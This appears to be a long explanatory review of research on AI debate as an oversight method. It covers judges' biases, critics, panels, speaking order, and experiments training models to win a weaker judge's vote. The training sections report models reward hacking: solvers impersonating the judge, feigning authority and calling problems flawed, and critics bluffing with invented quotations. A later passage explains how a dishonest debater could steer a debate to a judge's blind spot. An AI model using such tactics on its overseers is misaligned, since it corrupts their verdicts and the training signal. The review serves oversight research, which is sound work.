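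People also respond to order and to how much a speaker says, but that similarity doesn't make models good stand-ins for people. On the same debate transcripts, Khan and colleagues' human judges were slightly too cautious, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. Models can also differ from each other. When Carro and colleagues gave their model judges no belief to hold, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both answered about 85% of questions correctly before a debate. Afterwards, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90% (p = 0.044) and Claude's fell to 79% (p = 0.068). Claude's fall could be due to chance, but an experimenter who tested only one of the two models could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other, and about people.

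### Debate compared with the judge's own answer

Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Later models have overtaken all of these, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they are still useful because the study compared debate with both consultancy and the judge answering alone.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with Gemma 7B. Judges did better still when they read the article themselves.

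The benefit was much smaller on questions about mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5 judged more accurately with a debate than without one (p = 0.037), but for Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B did worse with a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was no weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers had trained these models more on answering questions directly than on judging debates.

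An opponent helped most clearly when the adviser could choose which answer to defend. On the questions with nothing hidden, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time. Without an opponent, it convinced judges about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts would have reinforced its mistakes. With an opponent, judges were much better at spotting wrong choices, though slightly worse at accepting right ones.

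Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, mostly when the questions were about an article the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found a larger effect, which also came mainly from questions about text hidden from the judge.

### Adding a critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested newer models on tasks with nothing hidden. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A second copy, the critic, says whether the solution is correct. The critic may agree with the proposer, whereas ordinary debate requires the second side to disagree. After two rounds, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition removes only the critic, so the proposer defends its solution alone.

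The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model sees examples of how one coloured grid turns into another and has to apply the same rule to a new grid. A computer can check the answers to both, but it will misgrade some if the answer key is wrong. In earlier debates on another set of programming problems, judges had appeared to approve wrong solutions far more often after a debate (90% compared with 30%). Elasky and colleagues traced much of this to faulty tests. One problem asked for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, which makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine.

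They scored judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. For each type of verdict, precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" verdicts and the F1 for "incorrect" verdicts. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves them all is right 80% of the time, but its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A judge that approves 72 of the 80 correct solutions and rejects 12 of the 20 incorrect ones is right 84% of the time, and its macro-F1 is 0.75.

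The table shows how many percentage points the critic added to macro-F1, and how often the judge did some checking of its own when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
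| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in the first three pairings. In the other two, the change could easily have been due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to show that a true gain of more than about five points is unlikely.

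The first gain depended partly on the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example itself. When the researchers removed these warnings, the judge did about eight points better without a critic but hardly any better with one, so the gain from adding a critic fell to 7.3 points. The warnings had sometimes led the judge to invent a bug in a correct program. But gpt-oss-20B did worse without them, partly because it stopped formatting its verdicts properly.

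### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. This was true in the three successful pairings. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by less than one point.

Debate can fail even when checking a solution is easier than producing one. All the debaters solved between 60% and 74% of the problems but judged between 76% and 91% of solutions correctly. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was also better at checking solutions than producing them, but the judge was already about as good at checking as the critic.

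The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them. One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total. A tree with three points has a total of at least five, but the proposer's program accepted a total of three. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, reran the examples supplied with the problem and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out itself, tried a case that neither debater had tested, and rejected the program.

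The gpt-oss judge failed to do this in another debate. The critic correctly warned that the program gave the wrong result when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table of checks, in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, though it had none. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence, so exposure failed even though the judge had been warned and could read the code.

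There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it is hard to tell how much each condition matters. The figures for checking are also approximate, because Claude Opus classified the judges' reasoning and no person verified the results. But the fall from 82% to 31% is too large for small classification errors to explain.

The two conditions could conflict when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. With a wider gap, the critic can contribute more, but its claims may be harder to check. The puzzle results are somewhat reassuring, because Gemini 3 Flash checked the critic's claims even though it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone. But each puzzle comes with examples that the judge can use to test a proposed rule, and many questions have nothing similar.

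Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger Qwen3.5-122B reduced the gain from the critic from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge did much better than the weaker one without a critic and no worse with one, so the critic had mostly been making up for the weaker judge's limitations.

### Approving wrong answers

The judges erred mostly by approving wrong solutions. In training, this does more damage than rejecting correct ones, because it rewards the proposer for faulty work. The table lists approvals of wrong solutions first, then rejections of correct ones, each as a percentage of all verdicts.

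| Judge | Solution only | Proposer's defence | Proposer and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

On the puzzles, the proposer's defence made Gemini and Claude more likely to approve both correct and wrong solutions. Adding a critic reversed much of the increase in wrong approvals while keeping the increase in correct ones.

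Debate cut Claude's approvals of wrong solutions from 27.7% to 18.5% compared with hearing only the proposer. These approvals were slightly more common with debate than when Claude saw the solution alone, but debate still improved its accuracy over that baseline by almost eliminating its rejections of correct solutions.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the later speeches. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the later speeches turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but did not make it noticeably more accurate. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. So for these judges, an independent objection seems to matter more than the exchange that follows it.

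### Speaking second

Elasky and colleagues had both sides write their speeches at the same time. An earlier experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), compared this with having the debaters take turns. Four models debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in every pairing but one.

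Having the last word probably helped, but how the models chose sides may also have contributed. Before each debate, one model read a description of the judge and picked a side. The researchers wrote the description to conflict with an opinion the model had given earlier. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, might read that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. The models often switched to the side such a judge would prefer, but rarely switched when they had no description. The models had been told to convince the judge, so this doesn't show that they would adapt to an audience without that instruction.

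The researchers had told the real judge, Haiku, to be objective, so it had no such opinions, and the experiment did not test whether appealing to a judge's opinions wins votes. Switching sides may even have lost the models votes, since they were more persuasive when they defended the opinions they had given earlier. When the models took turns, the first speaker usually chose its side and the second had to take the other. If the first speaker switched to suit an imaginary judge, it may have left the stronger side to its opponent. Haiku chose the same side in 86% of repeated debates on a question, even though the debaters changed, which suggests that its own opinions mattered a great deal.

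Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between turn-based and simultaneous debates. The two results are compatible because an advantage that helps the true side as often as the false side can largely cancel out in average accuracy.

The human judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates seemed to favour the first speaker instead, but this does not mean that people and models have opposite biases. The second speaker had only a fixed summary to answer, and so lost much of the usual benefit of replying. The stories may also explain some of the apparent preference, and the questions had a correct answer, whereas the moral dilemmas did not. A fair comparison would give people and models the same debates in both orders.

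### Errors an opponent reduces, leaves or adds

An opponent most clearly helps by making the judge less likely to approve a wrong answer because its defender sounds convincing. More text alone does not have this effect. Elasky and colleagues found that, on the programming problems, adding a second proposer that defended its own solution did not reliably help the Qwen3.5-35B judge and made the Qwen3-4B judge less accurate.

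An opponent is less useful when it shares the judge's mistake. In the puzzle debates, nearly every judge that approved a wrong grid had accepted the proposer's rule and checked the grid against it, instead of testing the rule against the puzzle. Critics that missed an error had usually done the same. In the successful pairings, the judge's final macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so whatever misled the critic probably misled the judge too. An opponent also does not remove a judge's preference for long arguments, although it can write a long argument of its own.

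Other errors come from the debate format. Kenton and colleagues found that judges' preference for the first or second answer was stronger in debate than in consultancy or when judges answered alone. Taking turns also gives one side the last word. Both problems can occur even when the debaters are equally skilled and neither tries to mislead the judge.

A critic can also introduce a new mistake. Critics objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of the programming debates, usually because they had worked through the code incorrectly, but in fewer than 2% of the puzzle debates. A false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge that doesn't run it, but the judge can check a false rule against several worked examples. These objections did little harm overall, since judges rejected no more correct programs with a critic than without one. However, the critics had not been trained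 to win, and they misread the code by accident.

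## Training debaters to win a biased judge's vote

Training would reward a critic equally for misreading a program and for reading it correctly, as long as the judge accepted the objection. Experiments with untrained debaters measure how much a judge's bias helps a debater in one debate, but over many thousands of training debates, an advantage of a few points can come to shape how the debaters argue.

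Suppose 2% of a debater's speeches contain needless jargon, and these win 60% of the time while the rest win 50%. If each round of training makes speeches more common in proportion to how often they win, the odds that a speech contains jargon grow by a fifth every round. Jargon appears in about half the speeches after 21 rounds and in 97% after 40. In a real debate, the advantage would shrink if the opponent also used jargon or learned to answer it. Quoting the decisive evidence would spread even faster if it won 70% of the time, but it might not displace jargon, because a speech can contain both.

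A judge's average accuracy before the debaters are trained is a poor guide to her accuracy afterwards. Suppose she is right in 95% of ordinary debates and in 40% of a rare kind that makes up one debate in a hundred. Her average accuracy is just over 94%, but it falls to 40% if training turns every debate into the rare kind. The error that matters most is the worst one a debater can learn to cause, and a test on debates from before training may include too few of the rare kind to reveal it.

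Models do find such errors when they train against a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models had no opponent to object to their answers and trained against judges that reasoned before scoring. They learned to write adversarial outputs that earned high scores. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark scored by a language model, so a trick learned against one judge can work on others.

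### An early success with hidden texts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. The reward was the judge's confidence in the debater's answer. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

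The researchers also showed the judge two consultants' speeches side by side, one for each answer, with neither consultant having seen the other's speech. This closed most of the accuracy gap between consultancy and debate, so the judge seems to have gained more from seeing both cases than from the rebuttals. The researchers first had to retrain the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, because the original agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time.

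### Adding a critic to training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a model instead of human raters. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated and which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below the judge's accuracy but soon surpassed it.

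In the version without an opponent, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The model's reward was *r*, the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. A single model played both the solver and the critic. The critic didn't have to defend a rival answer, so this was a looser form of debate than one with two assigned answers. These two versions used the correct answers only to measure the results. A third version rewarded correct answers directly, which gave a rough ceiling.

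Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to win approval for wrong answers. It adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts, declared problems flawed and inserted comments written to look like the judge's or the critic's words. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

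The DeepMind team tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge approves, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 70 of the correct solutions and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge's coefficient is then 0.58. If a more persuasive solver gets it to approve 74 correct solutions and 22 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, but its coefficient falls to 0.24.

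With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between them. The team consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

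The comparison somewhat favors debate. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs for stability, and only half of each batch trained the solver. At any given step, the solver had therefore practiced both mathematics and persuading the judge less, which may account for some of the judge's stability. Slower learning does not so easily explain the higher peak or why the solver stopped posing as the judge. The team pooled four debate runs and three without a critic, but had only one run with true answers. They also acknowledge that they overstated the statistical certainty of the two-point difference by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

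Persuasive skill also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. When the team trained the solver on only a fifth of the problems, rewarding true answers improved results on those problems much more than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the reward was the judge's votes. The team suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from problem to problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, fooling the judge on a few problems may be enough to teach the solver a habit that it then uses everywhere.

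### What the critic learned

The critic could hack the judge too. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its long critiques won on almost every problem. The DeepMind team think that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless designers restrict the players. They set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. The limits stopped the critic from winning almost every time but left it too little room to explain subtle errors. The main result is therefore evidence only for debate with length limits, since the preliminary runs are evidence against debate without them.

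Within the limits, the critic pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles seldom won a majority of votes. In most runs, the critic was instructed to put truth above winning and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, and it ended up behaving the same way as a critic instructed to attack.

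The reward could also override bad instructions. When the team told the solver to give wrong answers, training with or without a critic raised its accuracy to about the usual peak. The team calls this a mild test because a harmful aim a model has learned may be harder to remove than one in its instructions.

Another experiment tested whether a critic that can identify the right answer can also persuade a judge to accept it. The team stopped training the solver and based the critic's rewards on the answer key. When rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The team suggest that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from. Either explanation casts doubt on the premise that a judge will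 recognise a sound rebuttal.

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With that rebuttal, the solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal had made no difference with the standard judge because the critic alone had kept that judge's verdicts reliable.

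The arguments became less honest in front of the weakened judge. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. The solver began using capital letters and making accusations too in its rebuttals. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read a rebuttal, and the solutions improved.

### Better solutions and worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, found the same split, but sharper. They also trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics. Qwen3-30B played both roles, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The solver wrote a solution, the critic responded, the solver replied and the critic had the last word. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and ended between the accuracy reached without a critic and the accuracy reached by training with true answers.

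After the first 50 steps, however, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It often began by agreeing that a solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. This approach also worked on a stronger judge, the same Qwen3-30B model, but more slowly and less completely.

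A solver can improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, because it needs only a reward that favours correct solutions on average. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge approves 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so 82% of its verdicts are right. If spurious criticism cuts those approval rates to 45% and 5%, only 55% of its verdicts are right, but a correct solution is still 40 percentage points more likely to be approved than a wrong one. Wells and colleagues compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so a penalty that fell equally on all eight would cancel out. Learning would stop only if the criticism made the judge reject correct and wrong solutions alike.

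This may be acceptable to a developer who wants only the solutions, but it is less acceptable to one who also wants to rely on the critic or the judge's verdicts. Users of the solver also face a risk when the same model has learned to bluff as a critic, since it might bluff in its other work too. The DeepMind team leave open whether debate training makes models more or less deceptive outside the debate.

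Wells and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers worked harder on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the version without a critic.

### Selecting speeches instead of training debaters

Training is expensive, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) approximated it by selection in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization*. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then gave the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers calculated what would happen if each side drew *n* speeches at random and used the one that did best with the judge. If a speech ranks *k*th from the bottom among *N*, this procedure picks it with probability

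(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite among 50 solutions therefore has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1, 18% when *n* is 10 and 33% when *n* is 20. The method leaves the models unchanged, so it can suggest which way training would push them, but it cannot show a habit spreading from one question to another.

The 28 questions covered programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. Without a critic, stronger selection made programming solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy further on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Choosing the critic's most effective critiques made almost no difference on average.

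One published example shows how a critic can be right about a solution for the wrong reason. The task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a branching figure. For a centre joined to two other points, the program's formula gave 6. In one critique, the critic also got 6 and found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In another, the critic said the true answer was 4, and the judge gave the program a 0% chance.

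The true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first point and four more on average to reach the other. The program and the critic's figure were both wrong, and the judge had to answer in one word without working anything out. A reward based on that verdict would reinforce stating arithmetic confidently as well as searching for counterexamples.

### Why the critics behaved differently

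| | Optimisation | Task | Limit on each critique | Effect of the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind team | Training both roles | Hard competition mathematics | 50 to 150 words | Better solutions; judge reliable for longer |
| Wells and colleagues | Training both roles | Easier competition mathematics | 768 tokens, or several hundred words | Better solutions with the weak judge; many correct ones rejected |
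| Gould and colleagues | Selecting speeches | Programming, puzzles and proofs | One to three paragraphs | Better solutions; little gain from optimising the critic |

The DeepMind team point out that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of its problems before training, and think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. If most of its solutions were still correct after that, the critic had few real errors to report, and bluffing may have been its best chance of winning. The longer critiques probably helped the critic too. Speaking last cannot explain the whole difference, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment.

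The two training studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Like the critic in the other study, the DeepMind critic took over when it could write at length and bluffed when the judge was weak. In both studies, a critic improved the solutions but also exploited the judge when the conditions allowed.

There is a clearer disagreement about whether the critic needs training at all. Gould and colleagues found little benefit from optimising it, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs the solver did no better with a critic that wasn't trained alongside it than with no critic. One possible explanation is that a solver in a long training run has time to discover what a fixed critic misses, whereas picking the best of ten or twenty solutions applies much less pressure. Gould and colleagues suggest that optimising the critic might start to matter once the solver has learned to beat an ordinary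 one.

### When one small claim decides the debate

In all the 2026 experiments, the judge ruled on a whole solution. In OpenAI's more ambitious original proposal from 2018, debaters narrow a complicated dispute to a small claim that a person can judge directly. In this recursive form of debate, the judge's ruling on that claim settles the larger dispute.

In the 2026 talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards her blind spots. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows that such errors could let a dishonest debater win.

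In a debate about how many primes lie below a million, a judge who is wrong about one number can be led to accept a false total. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13, and is right about every other number. Alice states a total that is one too high. Each time she splits the range, she includes the extra prime in her count for the part that contains 91 and gives the true count for the other part. Bob has to challenge the count for the part containing 91, because the other count is true. After about twenty rounds, only 91 is left, the judge calls it prime, and Alice wins.

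Asking the judge again would not help, because her error is systematic. Bob could correct her in this debate by pointing out that 7 × 13 is 91, if the rules let him, because she can check the multiplication. He would have a harder time correcting a mistaken belief about how people usually behave, because no single calculation can disprove it.

The more final claims a debater can steer towards, the more likely it is that at least one is a blind spot for the judge. If the judge is systematically wrong about 2% of claims, and her errors are scattered independently, the chance of at least one blind spot is 18% among ten claims and 87% among a hundred. Alice also needs a false answer that depends on that claim, so these figures are upper limits on her chance of finding a blind spot she can use. Narrowing the dispute should also make each claim easier to judge and the judge's errors rarer. But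 Alice would not need to understand the judge's mistake to exploit it in training, since lies that happened to end at 91 would win and become more common.

Mathematical guarantees for debate do not remove this problem by themselves. Geoffrey Irving explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the theory starts from a long procedure that consults a person at the ends of its branches, and assumes that carrying it out in full would give a safe answer. Debate skips most of the steps. Researchers continue to improve the rules for debaters. For example, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives worst-case guarantees for sufficiently stable problems, based on dominant strategies, which are best whatever the opponent does. But better rules are of limited use if the person is reliably wrong about the claim the debate ends on.

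Carro and colleagues note that their debaters argued fixed statements, so their results measure a judge's average performance, not its performance on the worst claim a debater could reach. Testing the worst case would require training debaters who can choose which small claim the judge finally decides. The DeepMind team and Wells and colleagues let the solver choose its answer, but not the claim that would decide the verdict.

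## Panels, rules and aids that protect the judge

If a judge believes that 91 is prime, two colleagues who know that 7 × 13 is 91 could outvote her. If they share her belief, their votes only confirm her mistake, and she needs a debater who can show her the multiplication. Other remedies also work only on some errors. The table matches some common errors with the remedies most likely to correct them and shows how far researchers have tested each remedy.

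| Error | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | A panel that votes | Debate experiments with people and models |
| Favouring the first or last speech | Simultaneous speeches, or a second reading in reverse order | Debate experiments with models |
| Being swayed by volume | Length limits | Training experiments with models |
| Believing invented evidence | Verified quotations | Debate experiment with a model judge |
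| Missing ambiguity and evasion | Cross-examination | Informal debates between people |
| Judging unwelcome arguments more harshly | "Consider the opposite" | Psychology experiments outside debate |
| Attending to irrelevant material | Checklists | Recommended for courts |
| Not noticing manipulation | A third AI system that flags it | Proposal only |

### Why a shared error defeats a vote

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem assumes that judges choose between two answers, that each judge is right with the same probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. For an odd number of judges *n*, the majority is right with probability

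*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every possible majority, from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. If *p* is above one half, *P* approaches 1 as the panel grows. If *p* is below one half, *P* approaches 0.

Suppose that every judge falls for the same trick on one-fifth of questions, and that on the rest each judge is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. One judge is then right on 60% of all questions. A majority vote of three judges is right on about 68%, of seven on about 74%, and of twenty-five on just under 80%. Adding more judges can't raise accuracy above 80%, because they all get the same fifth wrong.

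Unanimous agreement among these judges is a bad sign, because over a hundred questions all seven would agree about 31 times and be wrong on 20 of those. Training could also lower the highest accuracy a panel can reach. If debaters learned to use the trick on half the questions instead of a fifth, the panel of seven would score only 46%.

The panel can do better on the trick questions only if enough of its members see through the trick. If only two of the seven did, they would always lose the vote. If five did, and each was still right 75% of the time, the majority would get about 63% of the trick questions right.

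### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had each judged a debate alone into 72 groups of three, so that everyone in a group had read the same debate. They then worked out what each group would have decided by simple majority. The groups would have been right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards.

In a confidence-weighted vote, each verdict counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, so one judge who reports a confidence of 90 outvotes two who report 40 and 45. With this rule, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests), the highest of any arrangement of human judges in the study. But 47 groups were correct under this rule and 45 under simple majority voting, a difference far too small to show that weighting helped.

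The rise of nearly 20 points is the change in group votes from before the debate to after it, so it measures the debate's effect on the groups. Comparing the groups with individual judges better shows what grouping added. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. If three such judges made independent errors, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, very close to what the researchers found. Tripling the number of judges therefore seems to have raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

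Group members shared some errors, though. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 86% of groups where most members held a true general belief about the topic, but in only 44% of groups where most held a false one.

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right. They were in the debate and discussion experiments, where about 61% of all judges answered correctly, compared with 74% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75. But the debaters had not been trained to win. A debater who learned to make a few judges very sure of a false answer would gain more from a weighted vote than from an equal one.

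In another experiment, discussion did not help people reach better verdicts. After judging a debate alone, 127 people discussed it in small online chat groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. The debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this change was not significant after correction. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%. Six people had switched to the right answer and seven had switched away from it, while average confidence had risen by about five points.

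Talking had helped groups a great deal on the card selection task, where a member who saw the answer could demonstrate it to the others. The judges in the chat had no way to demonstrate what American policy on supersonic aircraft had been in the 1970s, and they had all read the same debate, so they had little new to tell one another. Designers who want judges to talk should record their verdicts and confidence first.

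### Panels of models

Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told either one or two copies in each panel to hold a false belief. After a debate, the majority vote was right in 95% of the panels where most copies held the true belief and in 12% of the panels where most held the false one. Overall accuracy was 54%, mainly because the researchers created equal numbers of the two kinds of panel. Panels of seven did not do reliably better.

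When the copies discussed the debate, they tended to conform. A judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for a judge in the majority. When the researchers required a unanimous decision, those figures became 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the panels that failed to agree, about 4% of them, as wrong.

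The paper also suggests that wrong answers were more persuasive than right ones in these discussions, which would be a serious problem for debate. Minority judges with a true belief changed their answers more often than those with a false one (29% compared with 21%), despite having been more confident. However, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14 before correction).

Discussion helped mixed panels, whose seven members came from five different models. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion (p = 0.006), while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. However, the mixed panels had been right 61.3% of the time before they read the debate, so about half the gain only restored accuracy they seemed to have lost while reading it.

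It is also unclear what made the mixed panels better. The researchers gave their members different personas, such as a religion and a political affiliation, as well as different underlying models, so either difference could explain the improvement. Members of mixed panels also complied less with the instruction to hold a false belief, so some may have already had the right answer and given it to the others. Carro and colleagues call their panel results preliminary and did not test voting in mixed panels.

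Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, had small models check answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions against the correct ones. The best five judges were each right between 88% and 90% of the time. If three of them had made independent errors, their majority would have been right more than 96% of the time, but voting added only 0.06 percentage points. Having three models criticise one another's verdicts over several rounds lowered accuracy in every version tested.

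Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often different AI judges make the same errors. They compared Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning, with language models from three developers. All of them graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same written criteria. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same developers also made these errors.

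Some of these "errors" may be disagreements with the human graders about how strictly to mark. The judges in these two studies also did not rule on debates between opposing advocates. Still, a designer who wants a varied panel would do better to measure how often its members make the same mistakes than to count the companies that built them.

### Rules for debaters

Rules can remove an opportunity to exploit the judge without changing the judge. One of the simplest is to have the judge read each debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues found that order strongly affects some judges. After a debate, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 42% when it came second. For the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for either position.

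Averaging the two readings stops the first speaker from benefiting overall, but it doesn't give the judge the information she missed. Gemma's average was 47.5%, well below the 72% it had scored before it read any debate. The second reading also doubles the work of judging. It may be more useful for detecting verdicts that change with the speaking order than for averaging. The designer can then discard those verdicts or send the debates to someone else.

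When debaters speak simultaneously, neither can answer the other's final speech, so either can save a doubtful claim for the end. A designer could forbid new claims in the last round, as debating tournaments do, but the judge would then have to notice which claims were new.

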